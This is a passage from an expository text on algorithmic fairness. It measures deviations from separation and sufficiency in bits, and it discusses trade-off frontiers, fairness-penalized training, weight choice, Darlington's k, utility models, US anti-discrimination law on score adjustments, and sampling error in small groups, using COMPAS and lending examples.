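Calibration, Spanning and base rate tracking are conditions that a rule either meets or fails. Another approach keeps separation and sufficiency as they are, accepts that a rule will usually miss at least one of them, and measures by how much. Benger and Ligett set this out most fully in their 2025 paper on mapping the trade-offs. They define two deviations, each of which is zero exactly when its criterion holds:

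Δsep = I(A;R|Y)

Δsuff = I(A;Y|R)

A is the group and Y the true outcome, as before, while R can now be either a score or a yes-or-no decision. I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A yes-or-no quantity that is yes with probability x has an uncertainty of

H(x) = −x·log₂(x) − (1 − x)·log₂(1 − x)

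This is 1 bit when x = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose Groups 1 and 2 have 1,000 applicants each and the lender gives them the same error rates, so that it approves 55% of Group 1, 45% of Group 2 and 50% overall. Then

I(A;R) = H(0.50) − ½[H(0.55) + H(0.45)] = 1 − 0.9928 = 0.0072 bits

An approval therefore carries almost no information about the applicant's group.

The bar in I(A;R|Y) restricts the comparison to people with the same outcome. If the lender instead gives the groups the same predictive values, it approves 80% of repayers in Group 1 and 37% in Group 2, and 30% and 6% of defaulters. The mutual information between group and decision is then 0.134 bits among repayers and 0.076 bits among defaulters. Repayers make up 40% of all applicants, so Δsep is 0.4 × 0.134 + 0.6 × 0.076 = 0.099 bits. Δsuff is calculated the same way from the predictive values, and it is zero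 here because they are equal across groups.

ProPublica's counts for COMPAS give a Δsep of 0.0323 bits and a Δsuff of 0.0020. By this measure the higher-risk label is about sixteen times as far from separation as from sufficiency.

### How the two deviations are linked

The decision and the outcome together carry a certain amount of information about a person's group. One can add it up by starting with the decision and then counting what the outcome adds, or the other way round, and the total has to be the same:

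I(A;R) + I(A;Y|R) = I(A;Y) + I(A;R|Y)

The two conditional terms are Δsuff and Δsep, so

Δsuff − Δsep = I(A;Y) − I(A;R)

Benger and Ligett derive this while proving another theorem. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) had already stated it, and it also follows from subtracting one formula from another in Hertweck and Räz's *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021).

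I(A;Y) depends only on the sizes and base rates of the groups, which the lender cannot change. For a yes-or-no rule, I(A;R) depends only on the groups' sizes and selection rates. So for given groups, the selection rates alone determine which criterion a rule is further from, and by how many bits. In the COMPAS data, rearrest carries 0.0102 bits of information about race and the higher-risk label carries 0.0404, so Δsep exceeds Δsuff by 0.030 bits.

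The two deviations, Δsep and Δsuff, are equal when R and Y carry the same amount of information about the group. This happens when each group's selection rate equals its base rate, which is the strict form of Thorndike's rule. Each group then has as many false positives as false negatives (FP = FN), so swapping the decision with the outcome leaves every count unchanged. Since the swap also turns Δsep into Δsuff, the two must be equal.

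The table checks this on the lending example, where I(A;Y) is 0.0303 bits.

| Rule | Selection rates | I(A;R) | Δsep | Δsuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same predictive values in both groups | 0.550, 0.154 | 0.1296 | 0.0993 | 0 |
| Two-weight family at (0.67, 0.33) | 0.550, 0.308 | 0.0436 | 0.0199 | 0.0066 |
| Selection rate equal to base rate, using a score | 0.500, 0.300 | 0.0303 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
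| Selection rate equal to base rate, by lottery | 0.500, 0.300 | 0.0303 | 0.0291 | 0.0291 |
| Same error rates in both groups | 0.550, 0.450 | 0.0072 | 0 | 0.0231 |
| Refuse everyone | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0303 |

In every row, Δsuff − Δsep is 0.0303 − I(A;R), so the two deviations are equal when I(A;R) is 0.0303. Equal deviations need not be small, however. A lottery that gives each group the right number of loans is just as balanced as a good score but almost three times as far from both criteria.

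Thorndike's rule is not the only rule that makes the two deviations equal. A lender that approved about 60% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2 would also have equal deviations, because those selection rates happen to carry as much information about the group as the outcomes do. But that equality holds only for mutual information, whereas the symmetry between FP and FN under Thorndike's rule gives equal deviations under any measure that treats the two criteria alike.

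The looser form of Thorndike's rule, which requires the same ratio of selection rate to base rate in each group, does not guarantee a balance between separation and sufficiency either. In Cole's Case B, where the college has fewer places than applicants who would succeed, the rule gives a Δsuff of about 0.013 bits and a Δsep of about 0.001 bits, so it is much closer to separation, as the cut-offs suggested.

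### The frontier

Benger and Ligett ask which pairs of deviations from separation and sufficiency a lender can achieve with given applicant data X. The lender may process X in any way, including at random. Their main result is that the achievable pairs form a convex region, meaning that every point on the straight line between two achievable pairs is also achievable.

Two rules can be combined by tossing a coin for each applicant to decide which one applies, and recording with each decision which rule produced it. The toss is independent of group and outcome, so the combined rule's deviation from each criterion is the average of the two original deviations. A biased coin gives any other point on the line between the two rules.

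If the lender does not record the coin flip, R is a plain yes or no again, and the deviations are no longer averages of the two rules' deviations. For example, an equal mixture of the first and fifth rules in the table has a Δsep of 0.050 and a Δsuff of 0.012 if the lender records the flip, but these fall to 0.023 and 0.008 if it does not. Dropping the record can never raise Δsep, because discarding part of R cannot add information about the group. It can raise Δsuff, for the same reason that applying a cut-off to a calibrated score can violate sufficiency. The convexity result therefore covers rules whose output can take several values, but does not guarantee a convex region for rules that output only yes or no.

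The lower edge of the region gives the smallest Δsuff possible at each level of Δsep. At its left end Δsep is zero, which a lender can always achieve by refusing everyone. At its right end Δsep is the largest that any rule based on X can have, which the lender reaches by passing on X unprocessed.

This edge is a real trade-off if X includes group membership, or at least everything that group membership could add to a prediction of Y. X itself then satisfies sufficiency, so Δsuff is zero at the edge's right end. Because the edge is convex and ends at its lowest possible value, it slopes down until Δsuff reaches zero. A rule on that stretch can get closer to one criterion only by moving away from the other. Economists call this stretch a Pareto frontier.

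Because the curve is convex, the first small departures from one criterion bring the largest gains on the other. The rules in the table need not lie on the frontier, but they show the same shape. Moving from the first rule to the second increases Δsuff by 0.007 bits and reduces Δsep by 0.079 bits. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) finds a similar shape in the trade-off between separation and predictive performance, measured by I(R;Y). On the Bank data set, a standard benchmark, performance fell steeply only as Δsep approached zero.

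The frontier does not include performance, which is a serious omission. Refusing everyone satisfies separation perfectly, and the table shows that its Δsuff is only about a third higher than a useful rule's with equal error rates. Benger and Ligett therefore describe the trade-off as three-way, between separation, sufficiency and I(R;Y). They prove that the best achievable performance never falls as the permitted Δsep rises.

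### When full sufficiency is out of reach

If the data lack group membership, the lower edge may rise again after falling, or never reach zero. The identity explains the second case. When Δsuff is zero, I(A;R) equals I(A;Y) + Δsep, so R must carry at least as much information about the group as the outcome does. But a lender that computes R from X cannot put more information about the group into R than X contains. Therefore

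Δsuff ≥ Δsep + I(A;Y) − I(A;X)

If X carries less information about the group than the outcome Y does, no rule based on X satisfies sufficiency. Benger and Ligett illustrate this with four kinds of applicant and 10,000 randomly generated rules. In one setting, X carried 0.035 bits about the group and Y carried 0.044, so every rule had a Δsuff of at least 0.009 bits.

This is a strong argument against deleting group membership and every proxy for it, at least for someone who wants sufficiency. In practice, addresses and job histories often reveal a good deal about race or sex, so the bound may not rule out sufficiency. Even then, sufficiency may be unreachable for other reasons.

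The same limit applies to anyone who works from someone else's output. Suppose a bank receives only the approvals and refusals of the lender that equalized error rates. These carry 0.0072 bits of information about the group, and sufficiency would require 0.0303, so the bank cannot make them satisfy sufficiency unless it obtains more data. An output that satisfies separation continues to satisfy it after any further processing that does not use group membership, so the bank cannot trade separation for sufficiency through such processing.

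### Training models to come close to both

Hertweck and Räz used these measures before Benger and Ligett did. They trained logistic regression models on three standard data sets (income, credit and COMPAS), penalizing one deviation at a time. Penalizing Δsep also reduced the gap in selection rates, and penalizing that gap also reduced Δsep. But penalizing Δsep did not reliably reduce Δsuff, and penalizing Δsuff reduced Δsep only on the credit data.

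They suggest that ordinary training already brings a model close to sufficiency, so there is little left to gain. Another reason is that Δsuff equals I(A;Y) + Δsep − I(A;R), so a penalty that lowers both Δsep and I(A;R) can leave Δsuff unchanged or raise it.

Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Impossibility*, measured deviations as differences in rates and asked when all of them can be small. Their theorem is a version, for yes-or-no decisions, of Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate result. If both criteria nearly hold, then either the groups have nearly the same odds of a positive outcome, or TPR, TNR, PPV and NPV are all close to 1 in both groups (or all close to 0, for a rule that is wrong about nearly everybody).

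The theorem assumes that no outcome or decision is rare in either group. It also does not specify its constants, so an auditor cannot use it to calculate how accurate a rule must be to keep every gap below, say, five points.

Gultchin and colleagues then trained models to be accurate while keeping the larger of the two deviations low. Their clearest success was on an artificial task, in which the model had to identify handwritten digits of 5 and above. The images were coloured red or green, and the colour served as the group. Although the groups' base rates were 69% and 29%, the model misclassified only about 4% of images, and the groups' TPR, FPR, PPV and NPV each differed by at most four points.

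On COMPAS data, where outcomes are much harder to predict, the same method left gaps of 9 points in TPR, 4 in FPR and 12 in PPV. A model without a fairness penalty had a TPR gap of about 20 points, so the method did move towards separation. The tradeoff was a PPV gap three times that of the COMPAS label itself. A penalty on the TPR gap alone left slightly larger gaps in TPR and FPR and a slightly smaller one in PPV.

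Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, explain when the two deviations move together. They split the information about group in the decision and the outcome into four parts, none of them negative:

| Information about the group that comes from | Counts towards Δsep | Counts towards Δsuff |
|---|---|---|
| The decision only | Yes | No |
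| The outcome only | No | Yes |
| Either one alone, because both contain it | No | No |
| The two together, but neither alone | Yes | Yes |

The last part is the least familiar. Suppose two groups are the same size, half the people in each would repay, and a lender approves only the repayers in one group and only the defaulters in the other. Neither the decision nor the outcome alone gives any information about a person's group, but together they identify it. The deviations from separation and sufficiency are then both one bit. Reducing this part brings a lender closer to both criteria, whereas reducing either of the first two brings it closer to only one.

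Under the strict form of Thorndike's rule, decision and outcome are related to the group in the same way, so the first two parts are zero and both deviations consist entirely of the shared part. This is why replacing the lottery with a score lowered both deviations from 0.029 to 0.010, and why perfect prediction would lower both to zero without changing the number of loans each group receives.

Hamman and Dutta also prove three results about rules that satisfy one criterion exactly. For example, if selection rates are equal, Δsuff is at least as large as Δsep. All three results follow from the identity alone, so the decomposition's contribution is the shared part.

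Their experiment trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the group. The outcome carried 0.037 bits about sex. Different fairness penalties gave these deviations:

| Penalty | Δsep | Δsuff |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Equalized odds | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Both | 0.000 | 0.037 |

With penalties for both criteria (last row), the model had the same values as one that predicts the same thing for everyone, satisfying separation but leaving all 0.037 bits in Δsuff. The penalty for equalized odds alone did better overall, coming almost as close to separation and much closer to sufficiency. Simply adding penalties is evidently an unreliable way to reach the frontier.

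### The best decisions under full sufficiency

A lender might require sufficiency and ask how close it can get to separation. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), Benger and Ligett solve this problem exactly for yes-or-no decisions based on calibrated scores.

Each group's scores determine which pairs of PPV and NPV the lender can achieve in that group. Sufficiency requires the same pair in both groups, so the lender must choose a pair from the overlap of the two sets. For any fixed overall selection rate, the pair with the highest PPV has both the lowest loss and the lowest Δsep, so the best rules lie on the edge of the overlap. The algorithm follows this edge piece by piece and finds the pair that minimizes either loss or Δsep. There, at least one group typically has a cut-off, with random selection only among people who score exactly at it. The other group usually needs a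 different rule, such as a partial lottery.

For this purpose, Benger and Ligett measure Δsep by total variation instead of mutual information. Δsep is then the average gap between the approval rate of a person's own group and the overall approval rate, both calculated among people with the same outcome. A value of 0.07 means an average gap of seven percentage points.

They applied the method to FICO credit scores, where not defaulting is the positive outcome, and to COMPAS. Their formula gives the Δsep values for the most accurate rules.

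| Rule | Accuracy | PPV | 1 − NPV | Δsep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, no fairness constraint | 88.2% | white 0.91, Black 0.79 | white 0.20, Black 0.13 | – |
| FICO, most accurate under sufficiency | 86.8% | 0.912 | 0.235 | 0.071 |
| FICO, closest to separation under sufficiency | 86.6% | 0.928 | 0.261 | 0.070 |
| COMPAS, no fairness constraint | 66.3% | white 0.66, Black 0.68 | white 0.33, Black 0.36 | – |
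| COMPAS, most accurate under sufficiency | 65.6% | 0.645 | 0.335 | 0.150 |
| COMPAS, closest to separation under sufficiency | 65.3% | 0.681 | 0.362 | 0.146 |

Requiring sufficiency lowers accuracy here by at most one and a half points. Benger and Ligett stress that, among sufficient rules, the one closest to separation is nearly as accurate as the most accurate one. But it is only slightly closer to separation. The average distance falls from 15.0 to 14.6 points on COMPAS, and by even less on FICO. Under full sufficiency, the difference in base rates determines most of the distance from separation, so a lender has to give up some sufficiency to get substantially closer.

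The COMPAS figures also assume that the scores are calibrated within each group, though they are only approximately so. Benger and Ligett made this assumption by assigning each score from 1 to 10 the rearrest rate of Black and white defendants combined.

A third test used California census data, with sex as the group and income above $50,000 as the outcome. The scores had to come from a trained model, so sufficiency held only approximately on new data. Over 100 random splits, the average gap in PPV fell from 3.6 points to 0.5, and accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%. Benger and Ligett warn that exact sufficiency becomes harder to achieve with more groups, since all the achievable sets must share a point, and they suggest minimizing the gaps instead.

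### Compared with the two-weight family

The frontier has a technical advantage over the two-weight family because it is continuous. A lender can move along it in small steps, while the family has a gap near equal weights. The frontier also does not depend on one group's rule staying fixed.

The distance from separation, Δsep, is much harder to explain than Thorndike's strict rule that each group receives as many loans as it has members who would repay. An applicant learns almost nothing from being told that the lender's Δsep is 0.010 bits. Hertweck and Räz themselves call the meaning of values between the extremes an open question. Xu proves an upper limit on the dependence between decisions and group that any test of a broad class could detect at a given Δsep, but this is more useful to a statistician than to an applicant.

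Total variation is easier to explain. In the lending example, full sufficiency gives a Δsep of 15 points, full separation gives a Δsuff of 7.6 points, and the strict form of Thorndike's rule gives 4.9 points for both. With total variation, the identity no longer holds, but the region of achievable pairs is still convex.

Neither measure shows which group a departure favours, so an auditor still needs the underlying rates. COMPAS, for example, departs from one criterion in Black defendants' favour and from the other against them.

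Both measures also average over people, so small groups get little weight. Suppose Group 2 had 50 applicants instead of 1,000, with the same error rates as Group 1. Its approved applicants would still repay 53% of the time, against 73% in Group 1, but Δsuff would fall from 0.023 to 0.004 bits. Benger and Ligett concede that one could call this an unfair approach to fairness, but argue that a measure based on the worst-off group can give too much weight to rare cases and distort training. Gultchin and colleagues used the largest gap instead, and their results varied widely between runs on a survey of school students in which one group made up only 10% of the sample.

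Small samples also make the deviations look larger than they are. By Xu's formula, the usual estimate of Δsep for two groups, two outcomes and two decisions is too high by about 1.44/n bits on average, where n is the number of people. This bias is negligible for ProPublica's sample, but for the 136 carpenters in the National Academies' data it is about 0.011 bits, which is about as large as Δsep for the lender that followed Thorndike's strict rule.

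## Choosing the weights

Anyone who uses the two-weight family has to choose λ1 and λ2, and the people with a claim to choose them want different things. A company that sells a risk score would not choose the same pair as the defendants it labels, and a legislature might choose differently from both. Hutchinson and Mitchell proposed encoding compromises because separation and sufficiency can serve competing interests, and they suggested drawing on economists' work on fair division. They gave no grounds for preferring one pair to another. The weights are hard to argue about directly because they are not costs, and their effect depends on the groups' base rates and on which group sets the standard.

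### Weights chosen after the results

In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe's defence corresponds to weights of (1, 0) and ProPublica's charge to (0, 1). Suppose Northpointe had waited for the results and then proposed a compromise. With λ1 = 1, condition (a) requires a λ2 of 0.13 and condition (b) requires 0.20, so no pair of positive weights satisfies both exactly, but a λ2 of 0.16 comes close. The table uses ProPublica's counts and adds the 1,064 defendants of other races to complete the full sample.

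| Weights | Ratio | Black | White | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (a) | 1.588 | 1.691 | 1.795 |
| | (b) | 1.537 | 1.405 | 1.404 |
| (1, 0.16) | (a) | 1.495 | 1.476 | 1.469 |
| | (b) | 1.360 | 1.339 | 1.354 |
| (1, 1) | (a) | 1.144 | 0.884 | 0.753 |
| | (b) | 0.848 | 1.075 | 1.140 |

At (1, 0.16), the ratios for all three groups are within 2% of each other under both conditions, but the false positive rates are 45% for Black defendants, 23% for white defendants and 19% for the others. The vendor could present these weights as a compromise that leans towards sufficiency, and only someone who recalculated the error rates would see how little it requires. The weights also determine which group seems to get too many labels. When λ2 is below 0.13, ratio (a) is higher for white defendants than for Black defendants, and above 0.13 the order reverses.

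The pattern in COMPAS is common. When one cut-off applies to everyone, the group with the lower average usually has both the lower TPR and the lower PPV, and some choice of weights can always balance these differences under condition (a). In Cole's Case B, the single cut-off that gives the minority group fewer than 5 of the 100 places satisfies condition (a) at weights of (1, λ2) for some λ2 below 0.01. Choosing the weights afterwards would therefore let most single cut-offs satisfy the condition.

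Correcting the data makes the problem worse. Barenstein found surplus recidivists in ProPublica's sample. If they are spread evenly across races and labels, then once they are removed, weights of about (1.46, 0.20) satisfy both conditions exactly for Black and white defendants. Yet the two groups' error rates are as far apart as before, and their PPVs differ by four points and their NPVs by five.

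A vendor could also shrink the weights, which pulls every ratio towards 1. At (1, 1), ratio (a) is 1.14 for Black defendants and 0.88 for white defendants. At (0.1, 0.1), it is 1.02 and 0.98. An auditor who allows a difference of 0.05 would fail COMPAS at the larger weights and pass it at the smaller ones. Anyone who sets a tolerance should therefore also fix the size of the weights, for instance by requiring the larger one to equal 1.

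Fixing the weights before anyone sees the results removes most of this freedom, but a vendor that has studied its tool on similar data can still predict which weights will suit it.

### Darlington's number

Darlington warned in 1971 that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Hutchinson and Mitchell repeat the warning about their own proposal. Darlington proposed instead to stop looking for a definition of cultural fairness and aim for what he called cultural optimality, in which the institution states openly how much predicted performance it will give up to select more people from a group.

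Cole describes a college that chooses a number k and treats a minority applicant with a predicted performance of Y as equal to a majority applicant with a predicted performance of Y + k. If C is 0 for minority applicants and 1 for majority applicants, the college ranks everyone by predicted Y − kC. When k = 0, this is the regression model.

Any pair of cut-offs implies some k, whether or not anyone chose it. In Case B, one point on the test predicts half a point of performance in both groups. Thorndike's rule sets the minority cut-off 0.67 points lower on the test, so its k is about a third of a standard deviation of performance. Equal opportunity implies a k of about 0.4.

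The same translation works for the two-weight family. In the earlier example, both groups have the ROC curve TPR = FPR^(1/4), the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the lender approves 70% of the repayers in Group 1. The last applicant approved in a group has odds of repaying equal to the group's overall odds times the slope of the curve, which is 1/(4 × TPR³). In Group 1 that gives odds of 0.73, or a 42% chance of repaying. With a yes-or-no outcome, k is the difference between the two groups in the lowest chance of repaying that the lender accepts.

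| (λ1, λ2), condition (a) alone | Lowest chance accepted in Group 2 | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 42% | 0 points |
| (1, 0.5) | 34% | 8 points |
| (1, 1) | 32% | 10 points |
| (0.5, 1) | 30% | 12 points |
| (0, 1) | 24% | 18 points |

A regulator or a bank's board could usefully debate whether to accept applicants from Group 2 whose chance of repaying is 10 points lower, but it is hard to imagine them debating λ2 in the same way. The translation also shows that fixed weights do not express a fixed policy. If Group 2's base rate were 0.1 instead of 0.3, equal opportunity would imply a k of 35 points instead of 18, even if nobody's views had changed.

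A lender that announces Darlington's k admits that it holds two groups to different standards, and some people will object to that on principle, however small k is. The same objection applies to most members of the family, as the last column of the table shows, but it is harder to see when the lender states weights instead of k.

### Expected utility

Petersen and Novick went further than Darlington in 1976. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, they thought that group parity criteria could permit the discrimination they were supposed to correct. They wanted institutions to assign a value to each possible outcome, counting the benefit to society of equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage, and to choose the decisions with the highest expected value.

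*An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection* (Petersen, 1976) gives the mathematics for cases where the value of a decision depends only on whether the person would reach the pass mark. The model covers institutions with or without a fixed number of places. It also allows for uncertainty in the estimated chances of success, which matters most for small groups.

In the lending example, suppose a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a refusal earns nothing. Group 1's cut-off of 42% is then right if a default costs 0.73 units, because the expected gain, 0.42 × 1, equals the expected loss, 0.58 × 0.73. To justify the 32% cut-off that Thorndike's rule sets for Group 2, the lender could value every loan to that group at an extra 0.18 units, or value a repaid loan there at 1.56 units. For equal opportunity, the extra value would be 0.32 units per loan, or a repaid loan would be worth 2.33 units.

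These value judgements differ, even though they lead to the same cut-off here. The first gives extra value to every loan to Group 2, and the second only to those that are repaid. If a default cost 4 units, the lender's ordinary cut-off would be 80%. The first judgement would lower it to 76% for Group 2 and the second to 72%. The weights λ1 and λ2 cannot express this distinction, and a lender that has stated its utilities does not need them, because the utilities already determine both cut-offs.

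Somebody has to choose the utilities too. Chen and Novick (1982) say that decision theory can help with educational and employment decisions "provided one can quantify the utilities" of the outcomes. They tested a method for doing part of this by fitting a smooth curve to the values a person attaches to different scores.

People do not always have consistent utilities to report. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people whose choices violated utility theory were not inclined to change them when he pointed this out. Psychometricians had more success with narrow questions. In one trial, 30 students gave apparently reliable answers about a hypothetical pass-or-fail decision in education. But people who each answer reliably can still disagree with one another, as a defendant and a judge do.

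The early debate gives little reason to expect agreement. Thorndike wrote in 1974 that judgements of fair use depend deeply on a person's values, and Linn wrote in 1976 that the models contain values that people need to discuss openly. In 2001, Cole reported that thirty years of research had produced no agreed way to decide whether a test is fair, and that professionals and the public often held different views of fairness. A survey that asked people to set λ1 and λ2 would face the same disagreements, and respondents would first have to understand what the weights do. Asking them to choose between rows of results, such as 184 good loans with 98 defaults or 210 good loans with 168 defaults, would at least give them a question they understand.

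The utility approach still has the advantage that people can give reasons for the values they choose. Two people who disagree about whether a repaid loan in Group 2 is worth 1.56 units can each point to considerations such as the effect of credit on a neighbourhood that banks have long avoided. A weight also hides who is made worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness left certain subgroups significantly worse off.

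### Different cut-offs and the law

Whether the lender needs a different cut-off for each group depends on the weights and on the kind of score it uses. If repayers have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and defaulters do too, a single cut-off produces separation. If the score is instead each person's actual chance of repaying, a single cut-off of 42% produces predictive parity on that curve. For members of the family between these two criteria, the lender needs two cut-offs with either kind of score.

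The US Employment Service used something close to two cut-offs from 1981, when it introduced group-adjusted scores without public debate. According to the National Academies committee that reviewed the practice in 1989, the Service turned each applicant's test results into a score for a family of jobs, and then into a percentile among people of the same group, with separate scales for Black, Hispanic and all other applicants. A Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 could both be at the 70th percentile, which gave them the same priority for referral to an employer. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment.

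The committee estimated the effect of the adjustment for a test that correlates 0.2 with job performance and on which the minority group averages 0.9 standard deviations lower. If employers saw the top 20% of majority applicants, they would see 4% of minority applicants under raw scores and 20% under adjusted scores. By the conversion used for Case B, the adjustment corresponds to a k of only 0.18 standard deviations of performance, because the test predicts performance so weakly. The committee also examined separation for scores, a rule that equalizes the distribution of scores among people who perform equally well. That rule referred 19% of minority applicants.

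Under the committee's formula for this rule, the Service would add (1 − r²)m to each minority score, where r is the test's correlation with performance and m is the gap between the groups' average scores. With r = 0.3 the bonus is 91% of the gap, and with r = 0.9 it would be 19%. A perfect test would need no bonus. Someone who dislikes score adjustments therefore has a strong reason to pay for better tests.

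Both adjusted rules lowered the correlation between scores and performance from about 0.22 to 0.20. The committee considered this loss trivial when an employer hires one applicant in three, but not when it can choose among 10 or 20 applicants for each opening. There was slight evidence that the test overpredicts minority workers' performance. If it does, the loss would be about twice as large.

The committee recommended adjustments to give able minority and majority applicants approximately equal chances of referral, which is effectively the equal opportunity criterion. It also asked the Department of Labor to consider a compromise, the Combined Rules Referral Plan, under which the Service would refer everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted score. In the committee's example, an employer with two openings asks to see four of ten applicants. Using raw scores, the Service would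 refer three white applicants and one Black applicant. Using adjusted scores, it would refer one white applicant and three Black applicants. Under the combined plan, it would refer three of each.

This compromise needs no weights because it refers everyone whom either rule would refer. It works only because the number of referrals can grow without adding jobs. The employer still hires two people, now from six candidates instead of four, and the committee admitted that white applicants could complain of diluted chances. Like Darlington, it warned that a compromise might fail to satisfy advocates on either side. A lender with money for 400 loans cannot add borrowers in the same way.

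The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibited these options for employment tests. Section 106 makes it unlawful to adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores for" applicants, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers referral as well as selection, so it would almost certainly apply to the second list in the Combined Rules plan. It would also apply to an openly stated k, and to every member of the two-weight family that needs a separate cutoff for each race or sex.

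Lewis explains that under the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, a test has an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and the employer must then be able to defend the test. The 4% and 20% in the committee's estimate fall far short of that standard. Most members of the family also fall short in the lending example. Equal opportunity only just passes, selecting 37.8% of Group 2 against 47.0% of Group 1, while Thorndike's rule selects 28.2% of Group 2 and fails. Lewis suggested that an employer could use Thorndike's ratio as a defence, by showing that a group's lower selection rate matched its lower success rate. The employer can no longer change the cut-offs to make the ratio match, but it can look for a better test or, as Lewis also suggested, recruit more minority applicants who are likely to succeed.

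The 1991 ban applies to employment. Colleges lost the same option when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination by lenders but does not adopt the four-fifths rule, as Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. Hellman's conclusion that different thresholds for different races amount to disparate treatment would also apply to lenders.

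Separate cut-offs can also fail for practical reasons. Narla tested standard software that tries to equalize either selection rates or error rates by setting such cut-offs. The eight test tasks included recidivism, lending and law school data. When the gap in selection rates was below 5 points, the new cut-offs widened it in three cases out of four. They narrowed it in nine of the 14 cases where it was above 20 points.

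In one lending task, the lowest-income quarter of borrowers was 2.8 times as likely as the highest-income quarter to be flagged as likely defaulters. Separate cut-offs brought the ratio to 0.97, but they flagged about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%, when only 20% defaulted. The software's objective, which differs from the original model's, may explain part of the increase. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would have missed the increase and reported a success.

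Narla also found that identical runs gave different results until the random seed was fixed, because the software chooses at random between cut-offs for some people. An applicant refused in one run might be approved in another with the same file.

### Small groups

The groups that fairness rules are meant to protect are often small, so chance can produce or hide a violation. Lewis studied this with a simulation in a November 1978 report for the Federal Aviation Administration. A computer drew 100 samples of 1,000 people from a single population and randomly labelled 100 people in each sample as the minority group. Lewis varied the selection rate, the success rate and the accuracy of the test, and compared Thorndike's ratio, TPR and PPV between the two groups.

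The groups came from the same population, so any difference between them was due to chance. Thorndike's ratio still differed by as much as 15%, and TPR and PPV by as much as 20%. Lewis had expected Thorndike's ratio to be the most robust because it does not use the correlation between test and performance, but found no compelling statistical reason to prefer any of the three. This was the easiest case, since real groups also differ for reasons other than chance.

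The same problem affects the carpenters in the National Academies' data. Only 16 of the Black carpenters were good workers, so the gap in Thorndike's ratio between Black and white carpenters is less than one standard error. The COMPAS gap at weights of (1, 1) is about seven standard errors, so chance does not explain it. But the λ2 of 0.13 that balances condition (a) depends on the small gap in PPV, and sampling error could have put λ2 near zero or near 0.25.

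Very small groups can also dominate a measure that takes the largest gap between any two groups. In Narla's test on COMPAS data, the held-out records included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one model, the largest gap in error rates was 100 percentage points with these groups included and 30 without groups of fewer than 30 people. Leaving out small groups makes the figures steadier, but then nobody checks how the tool treats the people in them.

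Sampling error also limits how precisely anyone can enforce a choice of weights. In the lending example, Thorndike's rule gives Group 2 a TPR of 0.612 and equal opportunity gives it 0.700. If an auditor has records for 100 applicants from Group 2, about 30 of whom would repay, the standard error of the TPR is 0.09, about as large as the difference between the two TPRs. With about 400 applicants, the difference would be two standard errors. To tell weights of (1, 1) from (1, 0.5) with the same confidence, the auditor would need nearly 9,000 applicants.
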